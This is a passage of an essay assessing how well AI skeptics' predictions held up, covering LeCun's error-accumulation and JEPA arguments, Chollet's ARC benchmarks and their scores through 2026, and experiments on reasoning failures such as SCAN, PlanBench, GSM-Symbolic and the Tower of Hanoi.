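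An experiment from 2025 suggests that the danger is real but avoidable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as words came up. The task took many easy steps in a row but no planning or outside knowledge. Models made more errors when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors. This happened with larger models too, but not with reasoning models. GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

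The best evidence for LeCun comes from longer tasks. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared models' success at software tasks with the time skilled people needed for them. The philosopher Toby Ord showed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fits these results well. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. But METR also found that the length of tasks models could complete with 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On Ord's model, the risk per minute therefore halved equally often. LeCun was right that longer tasks are harder, but he was wrong to expect the error rate to stay too high for the method to work.

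The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. With ten tokens a line and e = 0.01, the formula gives the shortened, 76,000-line version a chance of success of about one in 10³³⁰⁰. But Claude had Alpöge's guidance and could try again whenever Lean rejected a step. The proof is strong evidence that errors need not accumulate when a reliable checker catches them, but weaker evidence about subjects that lack one.

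### Reasoning one token at a time

LeCun made a more informative prediction in the March 2024 interview. He expected many systems that plan their answers to appear within a few years, and said their blueprint would be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive LLMs. These planning systems would search a space of abstract thoughts for the one that best fits the question before putting it into words.

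OpenAI announced o1 six months later. LeCun was right about the timing but wrong about the design, because reasoning models work through a problem by writing tokens one after another. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so anyone can check that it is an ordinary autoregressive network with different training.

He had based the prediction on the fact that an LLM does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question. He also noted that the total grows with the length of the answer. Reasoning models use this to do more computation on harder problems, by writing more. LeCun may have seen this possibility earlier. According to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), adding a planner or a chain of thought (written intermediate steps) to an LLM could solve the problem. If the notes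 are accurate, his 2024 position was less flexible than his position a year before.

In his Harvard slides, LeCun also listed "reasoning, planning, math" and the use of search engines and calculators among the things autoregressive LLMs are not good for. LLMs now do all of these routinely, although they still invent facts, another weakness he listed. Another slide demonstrated Meta's image generator with a request for a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. The hypothesis was proved with the help of an LLM 32 months later.

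### Predicting what matters

LeCun calls his alternative the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. He developed it because his group at Meta had gotten poor results from about ten years of training networks to predict video pixel by pixel. A camera panning across a room will reveal a carpet whose exact texture nobody could have predicted, and a network that must predict every pixel wastes resources on it.

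A JEPA instead works in four steps:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns part of a video, x, into a list of numbers that describes it, Enc(x).
2. A second encoder does the same for the complete or later video, y.
3. A predictor tries to work out Enc(y) from Enc(x).
4. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and Enc(y).

Since the network never has to reproduce y, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. In a video of a windy day, it can record that leaves are moving and ignore the path of each one. But the encoders can also describe every video with the same numbers, which makes the predictions always correct but useless. Researchers call this collapse. One of LeCun's remedies, VICReg, adds a penalty when descriptions of different inputs vary too little.

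When a JEPA controls a robot, its predictor also receives a proposed action. The system can then predict where several sequences of actions would lead and choose the one that ends nearest the goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories this way since the 1960s, but they wrote the equations by hand, whereas a JEPA would learn them. LeCun admits that nobody knows how to train a system to plan at several levels at once, from "go to the airport" down to standing up from a chair.

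JEPA has passed at least one test that its rivals failed. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, showed networks pairs of videos, one of which broke the laws of physics, for example by making an object vanish behind a screen. On one test, a JEPA trained on ordinary video made larger prediction errors on the impossible video in about 98 per cent of pairs. A network that predicted pixels and several LLMs that accept video scored close to chance. LeCun's theory implied this result and supporters of LLMs had no reason to expect it, so it counts as a novel prediction that came true. The comparison with LLMs is less direct, because they had to answer in words. On a harder test that Meta published a few months later, current video models did little better than chance, while people were almost always right.

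Meta's V-JEPA 2, also from 2025, applied the idea to robots. Meta trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms to pick up objects and put them down in laboratories that were not in its training data. If LeCun is right, a model that has learned from video should need little robot data, as this one did, though the tasks were simple.

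The broader claim that models which generate pixels cannot acquire such knowledge looks less secure. *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, reported that the company's video generator Veo 3 could solve simple mazes and simulate tool use without specific training. LeCun has also changed his assessment of a related method. In 2022 he said that new work at Meta on filling in the masked parts of images "actually works very well". Two years later he named masked autoencoders, apparently the same method, as an example of what does not work.

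### The company and the deadlines

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after about twelve years and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs to develop these ideas. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that the company has $1.03 billion in funding. It also reports that researchers close to him published mathematical support for JEPA's training target in late May 2026, but found that current models remain brittle. The funding shows that some investors find his programme promising, but it is not a scientific result.

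LeCun now explains the success of LLMs by saying that "language is easy", a remark he made in Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He said that AI can pass the bar exam and write code, but that there are still no household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere. This is consistent with his long-held view that the physical world is the harder problem. But he had not predicted that language would be easy enough for LLMs to succeed at mathematics, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 he said it was surprising that LLMs understood more about language as they grew.

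He has not softened his conclusion. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called LLMs a dead end in July. In September, Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* summarized his talk at a computer vision conference as claiming that AI will never master the physical world through language and tokens alone. This claim repeats the "never" of 2022 but lacks an example as easy to check as the table.

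Two of LeCun's forecasts have dates. *A Philosophical Dive into Deep Learning* (muhtasham, 2023) recounts that at a debate in New York in March 2023, he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models. With fifteen months left, the leading LLMs are still autoregressive, and hundreds of millions of people use them. At Davos in January 2025, in a discussion published by the World Economic Forum, he said he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures to emerge within three to five years, between January 2028 and January 2030. He did not say how anyone would recognise it. Reasoning models should not count, because they already existed when he spoke. A JEPA that outperformed LLMs at tasks outside robotics and video would count.

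## Did François Chollet's ARC tests predict where models would fail?

François Chollet's objection to deep learning is easier to check than LeCun's because he turned it into a public test, with secret puzzles, human volunteers for comparison and, later, prize money. This makes his programme the best candidate for a progressive one among the skeptics. His first test, from 2019, correctly implied that making LLMs larger would not be enough. Models have beaten each later test much sooner than the one before.

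### Why skill is not enough

Before ARC, Chollet made a bolder claim. In *The limitations of deep learning*, published on the Keras Blog in July 2017, he wrote that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product manager's description of some software and write the code, even with millions of examples. He said that anything requiring reasoning was out of reach of "current deep learning techniques". LLMs now write programs from such descriptions every day. This doesn't refute him outright, because he limited his claim to "current" techniques, but his example was a poor guide to what deep learning would do.

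Two years later Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, changed the question from what a system can do to how much help it needed to get there. He argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Without its technical details, his definition is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)]

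Difficulty here means how far the test situations differ from anything the system has practised. If two systems learn the same game equally well, but one needs half as much total knowledge and experience, that one is twice as intelligent at the task.

The definition let Chollet answer the charge that skeptics move the goalposts whenever a machine masters something. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and can probably learn much else, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. Chollet redefined intelligence after machines had already beaten people at chess and Go, which looks like monster-barring, but he also supplied a test that machines might pass.

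### How an ARC puzzle works

That test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several small shapes, and the second shows only the shape that appears most often. The solver then receives a new first grid and must produce the matching second grid, with the right size and every cell correct. The 2019 rules allowed three attempts.

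Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret so that developers could not program the answers. The rules rely only on ideas he thought people have almost from birth, such as objects, counting, symmetry and contact. A system that depends on having seen similar material should therefore do badly, while people solve most of the puzzles without practice. Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach ARC.

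Chollet also suggested a way to solve ARC. A researcher would first write a small programming language for operations on grids, such as rotating a shape. A computer would then generate many short programs in this language, pick the most promising of those that reproduced the example pairs, and run them on the new grid.

### Five years near zero

Chollet was right about plain LLMs, which answer without working through intermediate steps. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on ARC in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (Chollet set up the ARC Prize foundation with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run competitions on the test.) LLMs improved enormously at most other things in those years. A much simpler method, which tried out combinations of hand-written operations, did better on ARC and won a 2020 competition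 with a score of about 20 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

In a June 2024 debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet said that existing methods had plateaued and doubted that scaling LLMs would solve ARC, but he called the question empirical, according to the summary in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*. His doubt about scaling was a novel prediction in Lakatos's sense, because committed supporters of scaling expected larger models to succeed.

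Chollet also told Patel that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years. He thought its success had ended the open publication of leading research and drawn almost everyone into working on LLMs. Nobody can test this claim, but it soon looked awkward because OpenAI produced the first model to do really well on ARC six months later. His complaint about secrecy has more support, since OpenAI did not publish how that model worked.

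ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score in that year's competition had already risen from 33 to 55.5 per cent. The breakthrough technique was test-time training, in which a network adjusts its weights on material related to a puzzle before answering it.

On 20 December 2024 ARC Prize announced that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7 per cent on 100 secret puzzles. It scored 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize later estimated that the first run cost $26 a puzzle and the second $4,560, compared with about $5 to pay a person.

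### What o3 confirmed

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". He had spoken of a plateau in June, but now advised people to expect such abilities to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". He also pointed out that the result supported his view, because o3 reasoned at test time and GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with any amount of extra computation. Later evidence supports him on this, since plain LLMs still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*.

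His explanation of o3's success is less well supported. He wrote that "architecture is everything", but DeepSeek's R1 differs from an ordinary LLM only in its training. He also guessed that o3 searches through possible lines of reasoning, which he counted as a kind of program search. He acknowledged that this was not quite the kind of search he had recommended, because o3's "programs" were instructions in ordinary language that it could not run and check. So o3's success confirmed that models needed to adapt at test time, but not that they needed symbolic programs to do it.

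OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75 per cent of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The secret puzzles had different rules, but practice with the format may have helped o3.

A modified form of the approach Chollet proposed in 2019 has since done well. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system in which LLM agents write and test a program for each puzzle. It scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that symbolic search without a neural network scored only 13.33 per cent on that version's public puzzles. These results support Chollet's view that program search works best when a neural network guides it. Frieder's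 agents also come closer than o3 did to what Chollet recommended, because they can run their programs and check the results.

### The second and third tests

| Test | Released | Early score | Later score | Interval from release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | o3 preview: 87.5% (December 2024) | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3: 3% (May 2025) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 95.8% (November 2026) | 20 months |
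| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model: 0.5% | GPT-6 Astra, adapted setup: 99.9% (September 2026) | 5 months |

ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but used rules with more steps, so people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. Before the test's release, Chollet predicted that o3 might score under 30 per cent even with a lot of computation, while a smart person would score over 95 per cent. o3's score of 3 per cent fits this prediction but is only a loose test of it, because OpenAI's released o3 was a different model from the preview and had less computation available.

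The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent. A year later, four teams passed 85 per cent and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of short games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a fairly good human tester:

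level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the tester took 10 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize stops a model that takes about five times as many actions as people do. In a game with five levels, a model that finished only the first level, just within that limit, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.3 per cent. The four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent in March 2026. Squaring lowers the scores of slow models, but these models had also made very little progress through the games.

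ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that at least two of about ten testers finished each game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

### How the setup changes the score

OpenAI's main complaint was about memory. The official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarise older material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

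ARC Prize had wanted a bare setup so that clever programming around a model couldn't inflate its score. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but he accepted them as long as the settings and costs were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other is adapted to each company's models.

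In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 and 100 per cent. Faisal reports that the highest score on the standard setup is 81.2 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The adapted score better measures what a model can do, because people also remember what they were thinking a move ago and OpenAI uses the same memory settings in its ordinary products. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies on equal terms. The best standard score also rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in just over five months, so memory settings alone do not explain the progress.

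### New predictions or replacement barriers?

Each new version of ARC could be a new prediction about what AI lacks or a replacement for a test that models have beaten. The history partly supports the first reading, because neither sequel was invented to excuse a defeat. ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, well before o3 beat its predecessor. Chollet's 2019 paper had also listed the lack of interaction as one of ARC's weaknesses and suggested letting the solver ask for new examples and get feedback.

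On the other hand, ARC's designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A low score at release therefore partly reflects how they chose the tasks, and it shows only that such tasks still exist. To make a risky prediction, they also have to say why models fail and what it would take to succeed.

The 2019 test did this, and so did *ARC-AGI-3*, which argued that reasoning models are "bound to task-specific training" and do well only where they know enough about a subject and their answers can be checked exactly during training. If that were right, a general model should struggle with games unlike any it has seen. Yet GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules. Unless OpenAI had trained the model on many similar games, the theory had failed within six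 months.

ARC Prize already suspected companies of something like this with the first two tests. Its evidence was that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colour ARC assigns to each number while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, which has been public since 2019, but not that practice explains its score.

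The suspicion also counts against the tests, because Chollet designed ARC so that nobody could get a high score just by training on practice data. If companies got their scores by generating huge numbers of similar puzzles, that design failed. Otherwise, their models learned new rules from a few examples, which is what he had called intelligence. One result suggests that skill at the puzzles can be quite narrow. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, compared with 3 per cent for o3. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence.

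### What passing was supposed to show

In 2019 Chollet wrote that if a machine solved ARC as well as people do, users could program an AI for a wide range of human tasks just by showing it a few examples. He called this highly speculative and said it might prove entirely wrong. The prediction has held up fairly well, since people now give a model a few examples of an office task and let it do the rest. Reasoning models also made useful coding agents possible, and ARC-AGI-1 detected their arrival when many other tests could not.

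His statements about AGI have been less consistent. TwinMind's *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI* summarises his conversation with Patel as saying that a score of 80 per cent, about the human average, could indicate AGI, preferably if the model had not trained on material that anticipated ARC. When o3 passed 80 per cent that December, Chollet said it was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks, and that ARC had never been an "acid test". It would have been more convincing to cite o3's training on ARC puzzles, since the conversation with Patel had already raised that issue.

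He then offered a new criterion, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This gives his series of tests a natural end, though the designers might fail to find such tasks only because they had run out of ideas.

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on 4 December and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will measure what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. They attribute the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs to abilities that ARC-AGI-3 already tests, such as planning and exploration. The organisers had already pointed to this gap in March, when *ARC-AGI-3* said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. But most people never produce such an innovation.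 If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions that ordinary people cannot make, a low score will not show that AI falls short of AGI by Chollet's criterion.

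## Which experiments on reasoning failures held up?

Most of the failures that skeptics measured were real. Their explanations have held up less well, because later models usually overcame failures that the experimenters had blamed on neural networks or language models in general. Two patterns of error have persisted in later models. Accuracy still falls as a task gets longer and when the correct answer is an improbable string of words.

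### A new verb

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematicity into an experiment. They invented a language, SCAN, with 20,910 commands that a network had to translate into actions, so that "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. During training the networks saw "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations but "jump" only by itself. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" should be able to work out "jump twice".

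The best network got 1.2 per cent of the new "jump" commands right. Networks of the same kinds had scored up to 99.8 per cent on new commands chosen at random, and 90.3 per cent when Lake and Baroni held back combinations of "turn left" instead of "jump". The action for turning left also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the training data still showed how it combines with other actions. Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data, and suspected that this was partly why the networks needed so much data.

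*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. In their original paper, Lake and Baroni had suggested fixing the failures by training a network on many small tasks with similar rules, so that it learns how to learn. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that this works. They trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, on a long series of miniature languages with different word meanings, and it then failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the "jump" commands. People who learned a similar invented language got about 80 per cent of their answers right, roughly the same as the network did on that language, although Lake and Baroni had suspected in 2017 that humans would have no trouble.

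The new network still failed on commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in its training data. Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already solved that problem in 2022 by prompting an existing LLM to break each command into parts. Given 14 examples, the LLM scored at least 99 per cent on every version of SCAN. The 2017 networks therefore failed because of how they had learned, and a network did not need built-in symbols to overcome that failure.

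### Stacking blocks under false names

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University made a stronger claim about LLMs. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) introduced a set of planning problems for them. In the best-known ones, the model must rearrange three to five blocks into given stacks, moving one at a time. A second version replaces the names, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and a block "craves" the one it sits on. The problem is the same, and a conventional planning program solves it just as easily.

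In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded that LLMs "cannot, by themselves, do planning". They thought the models were retrieving plans that resembled ones in their training data, which would explain why the models did so much worse with the false names. Like LeCun, they also argued that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. They proposed letting an LLM suggest plans and having a separate program check them.

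In September 2024, within a week of o1-preview's release, the group published its results in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The table shows these results alongside those from a later, much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025).

| Test | System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
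|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, 3–5 blocks | GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| | Llama 3.1, the best plain LLM | 63% | 0.8% |
| | o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| 360 tasks in eight domains | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 0% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% |
| | GPT-5 | 57% | 42% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 64% |
| | Best conventional planner | 65% | 65% |

Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 an "approximate reasoner", fundamentally different from the "approximate retrievers" before it. This looks like monster-barring, because it kept the claim "LLMs can't plan" true by moving the counterexample into another category. But they had published the counterexample themselves, and they set new tests that o1-preview mostly failed. It solved only 24 per cent of problems that needed at least 20 moves. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27 per cent of cases and usually produced a plan anyway.

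The new category did not last long. DeepSeek-R1, which is still an autoregressive LLM, solved 157 of the 360 harder tasks without outside tools. The 2025 and 2026 models also produced valid plans of more than 200 steps. Conventional planners still use far less computing power, since Corrêa and colleagues gave them only one processor core and 30 minutes per task. The tests accepted any valid plan, however long, and conventional planners are still better at finding the shortest one.

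Corrêa and colleagues checked whether Gemini solved the disguised tasks only because it recognised the original domains. Its written reasoning showed that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including a warehouse puzzle called Sokoban, from their structure, but never recognised the other four. Disguising the names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, so recognition explains little of its success.

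Kambhampati's group now disputes a different claim, that the intermediate steps a model writes show how it reached its answer. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) accept that models do better when they write these steps first. Kambhampati calls the steps "mumblings", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). His group also describes reinforcement learning as a version of its own 2024 proposal, with the checking program moved into training. This is partly right, because the 2024 paper had said that checked plans would make better training material. But the finished model plans without the checker, which the group had said an LLM could not do.

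Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested the claim about intermediate steps in *Beyond Semantics* by training transformers from scratch on problems with worked solutions. Networks trained on steps unrelated to the problem did about as well as those trained on correct steps, and better on unfamiliar tasks. This is a surprising result and a principled revision, but applying it to the largest reasoning models requires another extrapolation of the kind that failed before.

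### Five small kiwis

Skeptics could also use school mathematics to separate reasoning from recall. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned a popular set of word problems into templates so that they could change the names and numbers. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), they reported that models' accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and usually fell when the numbers changed.

Adding an irrelevant remark had the larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this cut accuracy by about 65 percentage points in the worst-affected model and by 17.5 in o1-preview. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs cannot reason logically and only imitate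 reasoning steps from their training data.

That explanation goes well beyond the evidence. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people, and a pupil may also assume that the small kiwis matter, because nearly every number in a school exercise does. The drop also does not show what misled the models, because the remark added both a number and a suggestion about how to use it. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (2026) separates the two by pairing each misleading remark with a harmless one that contains the same number.

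Current LLMs answer the kiwi question correctly, but this proves little because the example is famous. The 2024 results are better evidence, because accuracy fell only about a quarter as much for o1-preview as for the worst-affected model. That difference would be odd if no LLM could reason at all.

### 32,767 moves

The following June, Apple published the most widely discussed experiment of this kind. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty could be increased in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

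The player must move all the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight, and with more disks it fell to near zero in every model. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same point. The researchers concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus cited the result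 in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) as evidence for the weakness he had been describing since the 1990s.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, found two faults in the experiment. A 15-disk solution takes about five times the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed, so no model could have written it out. Apple also gave models zero for failing unsolvable cases of a puzzle about ferrying actors and their agents across a river, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple's revised paper dropped these cases and the towers of more than 12 disks.

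Neither fault explains the failures at eight disks, where a full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse comes well before the token limit and suggested that models cut long answers short on purpose. Some do, but Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of the 255 required. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer reached. So the collapse was real for these models, though Apple had exaggerated it.

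In his more useful experiment, Lawsen asked the models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves. In a small number of trials, they wrote programs for 15 disks with very high accuracy. The models knew the method but could not reliably carry it out move by move. Shojaee and colleagues objected that a teacher who sets integrals to be done by hand is not interested in what software can do. That is a fair reason to ban tools, but a teacher who wanted to know whether pupils understood the puzzle would not ask them for thousands of moves.

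The failure on the river puzzle is harder to dismiss. With three pairs the puzzle takes only 11 moves, yet Claude went wrong by about the fourth, so the solution's length doesn't explain the error. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained on few worked examples of it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that models can ferry more than 100 pairs, but this requires a boat that holds at least four people. The puzzle is then much easier, because two pairs can cross and one can row back every time.

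### Why accuracy collapses

The argument over long calculations had begun with multiplication. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time. They argued that transformers match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning a general method, and that their errors build up as the calculation grows. A year later the computer scientist Yuntian Deng found that GPT-4o struggled beyond four digits while o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits fairly well, though accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer.

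Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that covers both multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi. A transformer has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter for the next step, and it always gives a little weight to the wrong ones. In repetitive material these small errors tend to point the same way, so their typical total grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In the simplest version, with two directions in which it can go wrong and a noise level r, the formula is:

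accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with LeCun's assumption of a constant risk at each step. The figures are illustrative. They use r = 0.0001 and a constant risk chosen so that both assumptions give the same accuracy at length 50.

| Length | Accumulating noise | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 96% |
| 200 | 22% | 93% |
| 400 | 6% | 86% |

As noise accumulates, accuracy stays high and then drops steeply even though the mechanism hasn't changed, so a graph of it looks as if the model had suddenly lost the ability to reason. Raju and Netrapalli tested three reasoning models on eight tasks with 200,000 prompts. Their full formula fitted almost all the results, and the constant-risk formula fitted badly. The clear exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the full formula fitted only when they made the model follow a fixed procedure.

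They also derived a remedy, which was to label each digit with its place so that the model would be less likely to confuse similar digits. With such labels, Google's smaller model multiplied more accurately than its larger one did without them. This is good evidence for the noise account, though Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind and the theory covers only repetitive tasks. It doesn't explain why Claude went wrong so early in the river puzzle.

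Newer models still show the drop. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and found a threshold beyond which accuracy falls sharply, but cautioned that this does not mean the models stop reasoning. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found a similar collapse in leading models on problems with many dependent steps, and letting the models run code largely prevented it. Dziri and colleagues were therefore right about the pattern, but their stronger claim, that transformers cannot combine simple operations into long ones, now looks unnecessary to explain it.

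*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (May 2026) found that models had trouble with sets of small statements that contradict each other only because a total comes out odd when it should be even. Minsky and Papert used the same property, parity, in their 1969 case against single-layer networks. The study also found that some leading models made more notation errors than logic errors. Grok-4, for instance, left a remark beginning "Wait" in the middle of a formal proof.

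Explaining why a model failed can be as error-prone as the model itself. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) began as a study of models that notice part of a problem and then forget it. Half of the failures fitted more than one category, and the order in which the researchers applied the categories could change the share classed as "forgetting" by fifty percentage points. The test was also at fault, as with Apple's river crossings, because some translated questions lacked a necessary clause and the models had correctly solved a different problem.

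### Unlikely answers

Thomas McCoy and colleagues made the most successful prediction. They reasoned that LLMs, being trained to predict text, should favour probable text even where probability is irrelevant. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested this with mechanical tasks such as undoing a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. One test sentence asked whether some people were "building a bridge of their owl". Correct decoding gives "owl", but "own" is far more likely in English.

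GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the probable messages and 13 per cent of the improbable ones. This is more informative than a list of mistakes because the theory predicts which of two equally easy questions a model is more likely to get wrong. The theory also implies that the difference should persist as models improve overall, as long as they still begin by learning to predict text.

Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested this with o1. The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable messages to 92 per cent for the most probable. This gap was at least as large as GPT-4's in percentage points, but o1 lost half its accuracy on improbable messages, whereas GPT-4 had lost three-quarters. The two models were not tested on identical sets of messages. The newer model also used more tokens on improbable messages.

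Work on other tasks supports the same conclusion. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested comprehension of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, some describing plausible events and others implausible ones. On the easier questions about the most deeply nested sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 49 points when the events were implausible and by only 14 when they were plausible. Claude had been relying on plausibility, and reasoning reduced that reliance. Even with reasoning, it answered only about 60 per cent of the hardest questions correctly.

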